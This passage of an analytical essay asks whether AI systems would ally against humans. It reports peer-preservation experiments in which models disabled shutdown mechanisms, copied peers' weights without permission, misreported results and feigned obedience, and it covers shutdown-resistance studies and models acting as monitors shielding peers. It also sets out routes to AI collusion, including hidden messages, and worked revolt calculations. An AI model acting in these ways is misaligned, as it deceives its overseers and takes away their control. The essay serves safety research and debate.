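- In two, the peer's weights are on a server that is about to close, and the model has to move or delete files under rules that would destroy the weights.

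Potter and colleagues looked for four kinds of misconduct: misreporting results, interfering with the shutdown mechanism, behaving well only when monitored, and moving weights without permission. They supplied a history of the model's relationship with its peer, summed up in a trust score out of 10, but never told a model to protect its peer. The score was 9.5 for a good peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one. Some models came across this history in a company file during the task. Others also read about it in the prompt, or retrieved it from a memory summary before they started.

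Google's Gemini models protected their peers most. In *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Kahn (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a good peer in 99.7% of runs, and Gemini 3 Pro moved a peer's weights in up to 97% of runs. Every model also protected bad peers to some degree. The researchers repeated the weights test in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two programs that companies use to run agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still moved the weights frequently.

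Gizmodo's *LLMs Will Protect Each Other if Threatened, Study Finds* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task more often than any of the other six models in the first version of the study. It called the shutdown "unethical" and, in Kahn's account, argued that its peer deserved an appeal. Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers added later, also tended to refuse. An open refusal is much less dangerous than a secret intervention, because the humans know about it and can shut the peer down themselves.

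Five of the eight models are closed. The other three, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, are open-weight models from Chinese companies. Both groups protected peers, and whether a model was open or closed doesn't seem to explain how it did so. The Gemini and Claude models are all closed, but the Gemini models mostly acted covertly while the Claude models often refused openly. GLM-4.7 mostly misreported results. If a model's own position drove its behaviour, the open-weight models might have cared less about deletion, since deleting one copy of a widely downloaded model achieves very little. But the tests never drew attention to that difference, and a model may not consider whether its own weights are open when it acts.

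Model size may matter more. The replication tested five Qwen3.5 models with between 2 billion and 397 billion parameters, and found that the smaller ones generally protected peers more, though the decline with size was uneven. If models formed an alliance out of foresight, the more capable ones should be more inclined to join it. The result is only modest evidence against a strategic alliance, because the larger models may also be better at recognising a test.

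### Whose models the peers were

A Gemini model protecting another Gemini model is similar to the case of the OpenAI agents of July 2026, which had the same owner and mostly the same weights. A Gemini model protecting Claude would be much better evidence of solidarity among AI systems in general.

In one test of Gemini 3 Pro, the peer was called "Gemini Agent 2". *I’m Sorry Hal, I Can’t Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes it as a smaller agent. The name suggests that both came from Google, but doesn't establish whether they had the same weights. Toback, Kahn and Gizmodo don't identify the other models' peers. The good, neutral and bad conditions differed in how cooperative the peer had been, so comparing them can't show whether a model would protect a competitor's model as much as one from its own company.

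A direct test would change only the peer's maker and keep the history the same. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found that Claude models acting as graders shielded another Claude model's refusals far more often than other companies' models did. However, the researchers had chosen cases involving values that Claude models hold.

The argument from shutdown also has trouble explaining the effect of trust. Humans can shut down an uncooperative agent as easily as a cooperative one, so a shared vulnerability gives models no obvious reason to prefer the cooperative one. But people often do more for a colleague who has treated them well. Models' protection of bad peers could reflect a wider loyalty to AI or a reluctance to harm anyone.

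### A human in the peer's place

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* tried to separate these explanations. It first repeated the original tests on five of the eight models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and peer condition. In most scenarios, the effect of trust was in the same direction as in the original tests. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points.

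The replication then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job if the model gave them a low score. The relationship history stayed the same. Across the four models tested, protection of the human did not differ significantly from protection of the AI. An AI grader that read only the models' reports identified the subject as a person in at least 99.8% of the human runs, so the models had apparently detected the change.

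To see why this counts against loyalty to AI as a group, suppose that a model protects any colleague with a given history at a rate *g*. It adds *a* if the colleague is an AI system and *h* if the colleague is human. The two rates are then

*g* + *a* for the AI, and *g* + *h* for the human.

If models favoured other AIs, *a* would be larger than *h*. The replication found no sign of this. A general reluctance to harm a colleague would explain the result without any loyalty to AI.

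But the test measures only the difference between *a* and *h*, and both could be above zero. Companies train models to avoid harming people, so *h* may well be positive. If so, *a* is probably about as large, and the models may be giving AI systems a kind of concern their developers intended for humans. The replication also raises the question of whether models attribute too much moral standing to other agents.

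The harms were also unequal. A person who loses a job can find another, whereas shutdown may end an agent's work for good. A model that protected the human and the AI equally would be giving less weight to the AI's interests than to the human's if it considered shutdown much worse than dismissal, and more weight if it considered shutdown trivial.

The underlying rates may differ even though the experiment found no significant difference. With 50 runs on each side and rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points, so one comparison could easily miss a 10-point gap. The human test also can't cover moving weights, because an employee can't be copied to another server.

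Finally, none of these models had to choose between an AI system and a person. A model might protect both in separate tests and still side with one when their interests conflict. Potter and colleagues have also studied a forced choice between a peer and a human partner, which is closer to the situation in the argument from shutdown.

### Self-preservation and the wording of prompts

The argument from shutdown holds that AI systems would ally because each has an interest in its own survival, but some of the models seem to have protected themselves for a peer's sake. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1% of runs when it had no peer and in an average of 31% when it had one. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that if it were gone, its peer would "lose its partner".

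Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, found a similar effect in a separate experiment with four models. When the prompt mentioned a peer, GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation rose from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. Models that wanted to survive in order to pursue other goals would have had that reason with or without a peer, so the increase looks more like a response to the relationship described in the prompt. However, the models fell into three groups, one of which complied fully with shutdown decisions.

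Researchers had already been arguing about how much the wording of prompts explains models' resistance to their own shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, and how often they did so depended on the strength, clarity and position of the instruction to allow shutdown. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in a similar test and concluded that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. It stopped resisting when they told it that allowing shutdown took priority.

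In a different study, from March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers examined experiments in which models had used blackmail and other covert means to avoid shutdown. According to Kahn, the researchers attributed the behaviour largely to prompts that stressed how important it was for the model to achieve its goal. Without such language, the risk of scheming for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing. The researchers noted that businesses hardly ever write prompts like that.

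Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the peer-preservation study, answered that her team's prompts contained no such language. That is a good reply to this criticism, but the history supplied to the models may have had a similar influence. Reading about a trusted partner just before a task that would shut that partner down gives a model a strong hint about what matters in the scenario.

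Confusion about the instructions is a less convincing explanation, at least for Kimi K2.5. According to an AI grader used in the replication, this model noticed that its action conflicted with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead in 99% of the runs where it broke the rules. More reasoning increased peer-preservation in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2. If reasoning generally led models to discover a common interest with other AI systems, the effect should have been more consistent.

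### What the tests can establish

Some critics in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) suspect that the models recognised OpenBrain as a simulation. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai is not surprised by the results, because models learn from human data and he thinks humans are protective by default. Others object that the study treats models too much like people.

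Potter replied that her team had never claimed models have a genuine motive to preserve their peers, and that "peer-preservation" describes only the outcome. This defence is reasonable, but it also means the study can't establish solidarity. A model playing a loyal colleague in a story might behave differently if the other model were a stranger or a competitor. When researchers asked Gemini 3 Flash why it had not deleted Gemini Agent 2, it called the agent a "high-trust, high-performing asset", according to Toback. That sounds more like the personnel record it was given than an appeal to anything AI systems have in common.

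GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the transcripts for misreporting, feigned obedience and refusal. It could have misjudged some of them, although the replication included a manual check of 50. The highest Gemini rates are more reliable because the researchers could count disabled shutdown mechanisms and moved weights directly from the models' actions, without the grader.

Those rates may be out of date. When Potter and colleagues reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, they got different results from the ones they had published. Google may have changed something behind its API, but outsiders can't check. Researchers can keep a copy of an open-weight model such as DeepSeek V3.1 and repeat the test on the same weights.

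Counting only one kind of misconduct can also mislead. The replication tested OLMo-3-7B, a small open-weight model, at three stages of its later training. The combined rate of misconduct changed little, from 16.3 to 17.5 and then 15.1 percentage points. But the rate of moving weights fell from 9.1 points to 2.8, while feigned obedience rose from 0.7 to 5.0. Measuring only moved weights would have suggested that training had removed most of the misconduct.

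There is less evidence from ordinary use. Fortune (2026) reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems and found 698 cases, or about 0.4%, in which a system went against its user's intentions or acted deceptively or covertly. That count covers many kinds of misbehaviour and doesn't show how often models protect one another.

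Peer-preservation could cause trouble even without solidarity among AI systems. Companies increasingly use models to monitor other models, and Song warns that this oversight fails if the monitor protects the agent it is checking. Withholding the relationship history from the monitor might help, since models protected trusted peers most, but it probably wouldn't be enough, because models also protected peers they had reason to distrust.

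## What the cases share and where they differ

The peer-preservation tests put every model in the same fictional office, but real AI systems work under conditions that vary widely. The table compares these systems on the four measures.

| System | Risk of deletion | Risk of modification | Scarcity of resources | Dependence on particular people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Low for released weights, which Anthropic has promised to keep | Only Anthropic can retrain it | High, because newer models need the same chips | High: a few people at Anthropic decide whether it runs |
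| GPT-4o | Unknown, because OpenAI has promised nothing | Only OpenAI can retrain it, and did so often | High, for the same reason | High: OpenAI decides, though loyal users won it some time |
| Small Qwen models | Very low | Very high for any one copy | Low: a laptop is enough | Very low |
| Large Qwen models | Low | High for any one copy | High: they need data-centre chips | Moderate: few organisations can host them |
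| OpenAI's task agents | Certain for each run, usually within days | Low in an evaluation, higher in training | High: each run has a compute limit | Very low |
| An OpenClaw agent | High: its owner can delete the files in seconds | Very high: the owner and the agent can both edit them | Moderate: most calls to a model cost money | Very high: one owner |
| Moxie | High since its maker closed | High: owners can now alter it | High: nobody makes new bodies | Very high: each robot needs someone to run a server |
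| Waymo's driving system | Low for the software, though each car wears out | High: Waymo can update every car at once | Very high: cars, depots and electricity | Moderate: technicians are replaceable, but Waymo and the regulators are not |

Once a model's weights are published, nobody controls all the copies, so the model is less likely to be deleted and more likely to be modified. For a closed model, both risks can be low, but mainly after it is retired.

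Sorting the systems by the resources they need gives different groups. A large Qwen model needs the same kind of hardware as Claude, despite its open weights, while a small one needs very little. The OpenClaw agent and Moxie, which are cheap enough for one household to keep, depend most on particular people, while expensive systems depend more on institutions.

One running program can also belong to two rows. For example, an OpenClaw agent may use Claude as its model. If its owner switches it to a Qwen model on a home computer, Anthropic's retirement dates no longer affect the agent, but Claude loses a user. So the agent and the model that generates all its text would have opposite interests in the switch.

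### The case for a single position

A defender of the argument from shutdown can accept everything in the table and still say that it describes differences within one position. Somebody owns the hardware each system runs on, each running copy has somebody who can switch it off, and no system has rights it could enforce. Claude, for example, could not take Anthropic to court for breaking its promise to preserve the weights. On this view, even a system in good conditions could lose them at any time, like a tenant without a lease.

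This is a good argument that these systems share some interests. Tenants without leases would all gain from a law protecting tenants, and a law requiring companies to store retired models' weights would similarly benefit Claude, GPT-4o and perhaps the internal model that OpenAI locked away in July. Storage is cheap, so protecting one model would take little from another.

But a law requiring companies to keep every old model running would make the models compete for the same chips. The storage law would also do little for Qwen, which has plenty of copies, or for a task agent that cared only about its current run. Humans would have to enforce either law, so the systems that gained from it would have an interest in working courts and regulators, which is hard to combine with an interest in removing humans from control.

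The common position would matter much more if humans treated all AI systems alike. For example, an international agreement to destroy every model above a certain size would threaten Claude, GPT and the large Qwen models, whoever owned them. At present, most threats to an AI system come from its own company's budget, a newer model, a regulator with power over one product, or an owner who has lost interest.

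### Whether hostile systems would bargain with each other first

Systems that had no common position and disliked each other could also form an alliance. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, by Ruthenis, responds to a proposal to control very capable systems by setting them against one another, for instance by having one supervise another. It assumes that several systems of similar ability will soon surpass humans, that none of them cares about people, and that people hold resources all the systems want.

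Ruthenis outlines three ways AI systems might reach a deal that excluded humans. They might come to reason so similarly that each could predict the others' choices from its own and cooperate without communicating. They might inspect one another's code and build a joint successor whose values were a weighted sum of theirs. Or they might hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Ruthenis finds all of this plausible but thinks his conclusion doesn't depend on it, because powerful parties who hate each other already exploit weaker ones together. He thinks they can do this because they negotiate with each other faster than the weak can negotiate with anyone.

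His example is a tribe whose leader tries to play two colonial powers against each other. Between any two meetings with the leader, the powers meet many times without the leader. One hints at the leader's offer to gain an advantage in some other dispute. The other works out what is going on and makes a better offer. Eventually they divide the territory, though they still don't like each other.

Negotiating quickly would be an advantage, and OpenAI's agents could do something like it in July, when they understood terse messages that outsiders could barely follow. But speed doesn't ensure that agents keep their promises. Those agents had one owner and mostly the same weights, yet some ignored requests to leave a file alone, and others had to sign their messages to guard against impersonation.

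Systems from rival companies would find it harder to trust one another. Claude can't read GPT's weights, whereas OpenAI can read them, test the model in private and monitor what it writes. Most tools that would help two systems trust each other would also help their owners. If Claude could verify from GPT's internal workings that GPT would honour a secret bargain, OpenAI could probably use the same method to discover the bargain. If systems recruited one another by email, an investigator could pretend to be one of them and ask about the plan.

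This reply assumes that owners use such tools and that the tools work, but a system far more capable than its monitors might fool them. Open-weight models are also a partial exception. Any system with enough hardware could study Qwen's weights, so Ruthenis's point about inspecting code applies better to Qwen than to Claude. But humans can study those weights too, and neither humans nor AI systems can easily tell which version of Qwen is running on someone else's server.

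In another reply, a commenter on Ruthenis's essay rejected the assumption that none of the systems cares about people. The commenter expected systems partly aligned with human values to form a coalition around humanity, since its welfare would be the obvious thing to agree on. The remaining systems might then ally out of necessity, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War. Ruthenis conceded that he had not answered the strongest argument of this kind. The commenter seems right about any future like the present, in which companies train their models to care about people and partly succeed. In one set of experiments, models protected a human colleague about as much as an AI one.

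The commenters also disputed the history. Colonial powers often fought each other, and local peoples took sides. The Cherokee, for example, fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, probably in part because of their choice of allies. Ruthenis asked in return how often colonised peoples ended up better off. Both points are fair. Rivalry between strong powers can prevent an alliance without protecting the people caught between them, so the prospect of AI systems fighting each other should give humans little comfort.

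Another objection was that well-designed software has no opportunity to conspire because it forgets each task before starting the next. A system might evaluate a treatment plan for an intensive care patient, then check a building's structure milliseconds later with no memory of the patient. Many AI services do work this way, but OpenClaw gives its agents a memory by design, and OpenAI's task agents improvised one that lasted after their runs ended.

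### Whether having goals implies an interest in survival

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends the idea that survival is useful for almost any goal. He treats each course of action as a lottery, which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the one that results from its doing nothing. A surviving agent could also do nothing, and it usually has other options as well. An agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer the larger set of options.

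A system deciding whether to join a revolt has a harder choice, because it might be destroyed whether it joins or not. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine with an 11% chance each. A second option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the other nine should take the first option, while an agent that wants only one outcome should take the second.

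Two systems in the same position might therefore make opposite decisions about a revolt, because one that is easy to please has good reason to protect what it has, while one that is hard to please may prefer to risk it.

A system can want to keep running and still be willing to stop on request. David Thorstad, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares this to his dog, which would rather eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when told. If a doctor urgently asks a medical system to shut down, the request is also evidence that the system may be harming patients, so a system that cared about patients would have its own reason to comply. One that cared about neither patients nor doctors would not, but Thorstad says that merely having goals doesn't imply such indifference, so anyone who claims a system would be indifferent has to argue for it.

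The experiments are consistent with this. Some models have subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, but Thorstad notes that Google DeepMind's researchers eliminated this resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. The resistance also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system was going to replace them. If those models had a strong interest in survival, the news should have made them resist more. Behavior on a simple task is only weak evidence about higher-stakes situations, but these results don't suggest that all models resist being replaced by another AI system.

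Developers may be able to train away a system's interest in survival. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues with agents that collected coins in simple grid games and could sometimes make a game last longer. The researchers used a reward that gave the agents no reason to prefer long games to short ones, and the agents became almost indifferent to game length. The agents also missed coins they could have collected in longer games, which Thorstad considers a serious drawback. A company competing closely with others might refuse to accept that loss of performance. The interest in survival could then be stronger in some companies' systems than in others', even if all of them faced the same risk of shutdown.

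### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that a system does want to survive, and that a revolt has a probability *p* of succeeding. The system gains by joining if

*p* · V(win) + (1 − *p*) · V(fail) > V(now)

where V(win), V(fail) and V(now) are the values to that system of a successful revolt, a failed one and the present arrangement. As long as V(win) is greater than V(fail), this means that *p* must be greater than

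(V(now) − V(fail)) ÷ (V(win) − V(fail))

The values in the next table are invented. They range from 0, if the system never runs again, to 100, if it runs for as long as it could. Each system is assumed to care only about continuing to run, which for a task agent means continuing its current run.

| System | V(now) | V(win) | V(fail) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 50 | 70 | 10 | 67% |
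| Small open-weight model | 80 | 85 | 60 | 80% |
| Task agent | 2 | 50 | 0 | 4% |
| Robot fleet | 60 | 30 | 10 | No chance is enough |

The closed model has another year or two of service and might be revived afterwards. Victory would prevent its retirement but leave its data centre without human technicians, and failure would probably put it in restricted storage. The open-weight model would lose less by failing, since people would hide copies, but it also has little to gain. The task agent has almost nothing to lose. The robot fleet would be worse off after a victory than it is now, because nobody would make its tyres or repair its sensors.

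Some of these answers depend on facts that may change. If robots could build and repair one another, V(win) for the fleet might rise from 30 to 80, and the fleet would gain by joining a revolt that had more than a 71% chance of success. For a closed model, the date and terms of its retirement matter most. If its owner planned to delete it next week, V(now) might be 5 and V(fail) 0, and the model would gain by joining a revolt with just over a 7% chance of success.

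A promise to store the weights could make that model more cautious, but only if a revolt would cancel the promise. Suppose storage is worth 10 to the model. If the company would keep its promise even after a failed revolt, V(now) rises to 15 and V(fail) to 10, so the chance of success needed to justify a revolt rises only from 7% to 8%. If a revolt would cancel the promise, V(fail) stays at 0 and the chance needed rises to 21%. Anthropic's promise has no such condition. It may still reduce milder misbehaviour or build trust, but it would do little to deter a model that reasoned in this way.

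The systems would also have trouble starting a revolt together. If a revolt had a 30% chance of success, only the task agents would gain by joining. But they control little and their runs end within days, so alone they might have a 1% chance, which is too low even for them. The closed and open-weight models would wait until victory was likely. A revolt would need the robots' physical work, but the robots would stay out.

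Even the closed and open-weight models might do better to let others take the risk. A system that stays out may still benefit if the revolt succeeds, and if it fails, the system keeps V(now) instead of dropping to V(fail). One instance among millions hardly affects *p*, so it has little reason to join unless the winners would punish those who didn't. Copies of the same model could avoid this problem if they all decided alike, because each copy's choice would then indicate what the others would do. Ruthenis expects superhuman systems in general to reason that much alike. Current models from different companies don't seem to, since they responded very differently to a teammate's cheating in Vaid's experiments.

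The results change a great deal if a system cares about its goals but not its own survival. A task agent that wants somebody to solve its problem loses very little when its run ends, because a researcher can start another instance, so V(now) might be 60 instead of 2. If a successful revolt would not make a solution more likely, V(win) is also 60, and any risk of failure makes joining a mistake for the agent, which was previously the system most ready to revolt. A driving system whose goal was to get passengers home would also lose from a revolt that left it without passengers.

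Goals can also make a model more likely to revolt. For example, a model's only goal might be to use most of the world's chips for one pointless calculation. Humans would never allow this, so V(now) might be 5, V(fail) 0 and V(win) 90. The model would join any revolt with a better than 5.6% chance of success. Its conflict with humans comes almost entirely from its goal rather than its position, so it would make little difference whether its weights were closed or open.

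But such a system would also be in conflict with its allies. If *k* equally strong systems with incompatible goals divided the chips evenly after a victory, each would get 90/*k* in value, and *p* would have to exceed *k*/18. Two allies would need a chance of success above 11%, and ten would need one above 56%. With eighteen or more, even certain victory wouldn't be worth it. To be worth adding, a new ally would have to raise the chance of success by a larger proportion than it increased the number of shares. The problem would be less severe if a small share of the chips were worth nearly as much to each system as a large one, or if the allies could easily build Ruthenis's joint successor and combine their goals.

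### Making terms with some systems

Humans could reduce the appeal of a revolt by improving V(now). Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model from the study of war, in which two sides divide resources and fighting destroys some of them. If AI systems had a 50% chance of winning and a war would destroy 20% of the resources, each side could expect to get 40% by fighting. Any peaceful division that gave the AI side between 40% and 60% would be better for both. Goldstein still thinks war is fairly likely, because the sides may disagree about their chances of winning, or may not trust each other to keep a bargain while AI systems are rapidly gaining power.

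Goldstein argues that his analysis applies equally to one superintelligent agent, a swarm of copies or a union of different systems, because the structure of the game matters more than the structure of the agents. This seems to overlook how the agents' structure affects who can make a promise and keep it. Anthropic can make promises about Claude's weights that nobody can make about Qwen's, and a Qwen model couldn't vouch for the behaviour of its thousands of derivatives.

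Changes in power would also affect systems differently. In Goldstein's model, a side that is growing stronger has reason to delay a fight, while a side in decline may want to fight early. A newly released model might prefer to wait while it gained customers and abilities. The older model it was about to replace would have to act soon or not at all. Two models from the same company could therefore disagree about when to revolt even if both wanted to.

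These differences would allow humans to make separate offers to different systems. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) uses game theory to study people who have reason to oppose AI companies but disagree about whether current or future harms matter more. Its model helps explain why groups under a common threat gain by uniting, and why whoever threatens them gains by dividing them. If AI systems faced a common threat from humans, the same reasoning would favour offering good terms to the systems that were easiest to satisfy. A driving system, for example, might need only maintenance and a permit. Companies already treat their systems differently, but for commercial reasons rather than to divide them.

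### Workers who undercut one another

People in a common position have often fought each other. In *A Theory of Ethnic Antagonism*, the sociologist Edna Bonacich attributed much of the hostility between ethnic groups to split labour markets, in which employers can hire one group for far less than another to do the same job. She argued that the difference in price comes from the groups' resources and motives, which often go along with ethnicity, and not from ethnicity itself. Employers try to replace the expensive workers with cheaper ones. The expensive workers resist, and may campaign to exclude the cheaper group altogether or to establish a caste system that keeps it out of the better jobs. Bonacich counted both outcomes as victories for the higher-paid workers, because both prevent undercutting.

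The market for models is split in a similar way. Airbnb uses Qwen for work it could pay Anthropic or OpenAI to do with a closed model. A ban on Chinese open-weight models would resemble exclusion, and a rule barring them only from government work would be closer to a caste system.

Employers also benefit from such divisions during strikes. Isaac, McKane and Jacobs (2022), in *Pitting the Working Class against Itself*, analysed more than 4,500 American strikes from 1881 to 1886. Workers needed solidarity within their own firm to win, but that wasn't enough. The strongest predictor of a strike's outcome was whether the employer used replacement workers. The researchers quote the economist Mancur Olson, who observed that those who keep working during a strike may earn more than before, while the strikers earn nothing.

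Models that refused to work would be easy to replace. When Claude Fable 5 went offline in June 2026, the error message recommended Opus 4.8. If every instance of Fable 5 had gone on strike instead, customers could have made the same switch, or moved to GPT or Qwen. An effective strike would have to include models from rival companies and open-weight copies that anyone can start on their own hardware.

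Workers did sometimes overcome their divisions. Isaac and colleagues mention assemblies of the Knights of Labor, a union of the period, that included workers of different races and both sexes. *Racial Competition and Class Solidarity*, which compares nine American organising drives and strikes, notes that unions in the CIO, a federation formed in the 1930s, achieved interracial solidarity several times, though racial competition more often defeated such efforts. Unions held their members together with newspapers, clubs and a strong stigma against "scabs", and AI systems with different owners have nothing comparable. Goldstein suggests that these systems might begin with strikes at companies that use AI, then pool money, vote online and pay for their own protection, but each of these steps requires trust, which rival systems lack.

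The comparison with workers fails in at least three ways. Expensive workers fight undercutting because they lose wages, but Claude earns none. Its owner gets the money, and Anthropic and OpenAI, not their models, warned policymakers about open weights. Cheap labour is also limited by the number of people willing to do it, while Airbnb can run as many copies of Qwen as its servers can hold. And a union can end undercutting by winning equal pay for the cheaper workers, but Claude could not do this for Qwen because Alibaba gives the weights away.

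Because the models earn no wages, open hostility is less likely between them than between groups of workers. They also lack the most common reason workers unite, which is to defend their pay.

### If systems gained resources or changed owners

Some differences between systems might shrink if the systems had their own resources. An OpenClaw agent that paid its own bills and a Claude model with its own data centre would be in more similar positions than they are now, but they would also bid against each other for chips, electricity and repairs.

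More power could have the same effect. Tarsney notes that one agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. If friends ordering pizza will all accept any topping one of them suggests, each of them can get any pizza they want. Agents that want different things and refuse to give way are at least partly rivals. Tarsney also argues that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and may be little help in predicting how agents behave in a world with many strong parties. But a system close to absolute power would threaten other AI systems as well as humans, and the other systems would have reason to help humans stop it.

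A change of owner or access can suddenly alter a system's position. If OpenAI published GPT-4o's weights, the model would become much harder to delete and much easier to alter. If Alphabet sold Waymo, the driving system would have the same cars, but different people would decide its future. The possibility of such changes would make alliances between systems hard to maintain, because any member might soon have different interests or a new owner who retrained it.

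Mergers and nationalisation could do more than anything else to give AI systems a common position. If one company or government controlled most of the world's advanced chips, closed models and robots, it could retire, retrain or switch off nearly all AI systems under a single policy, and rival owners could do little to protect them. The systems would still compete for hardware, but the argument from shutdown would fit their situation much better than it does now. Keeping control divided among many owners makes a common position less likely, but it also makes it harder to stop every copy of a dangerous model.
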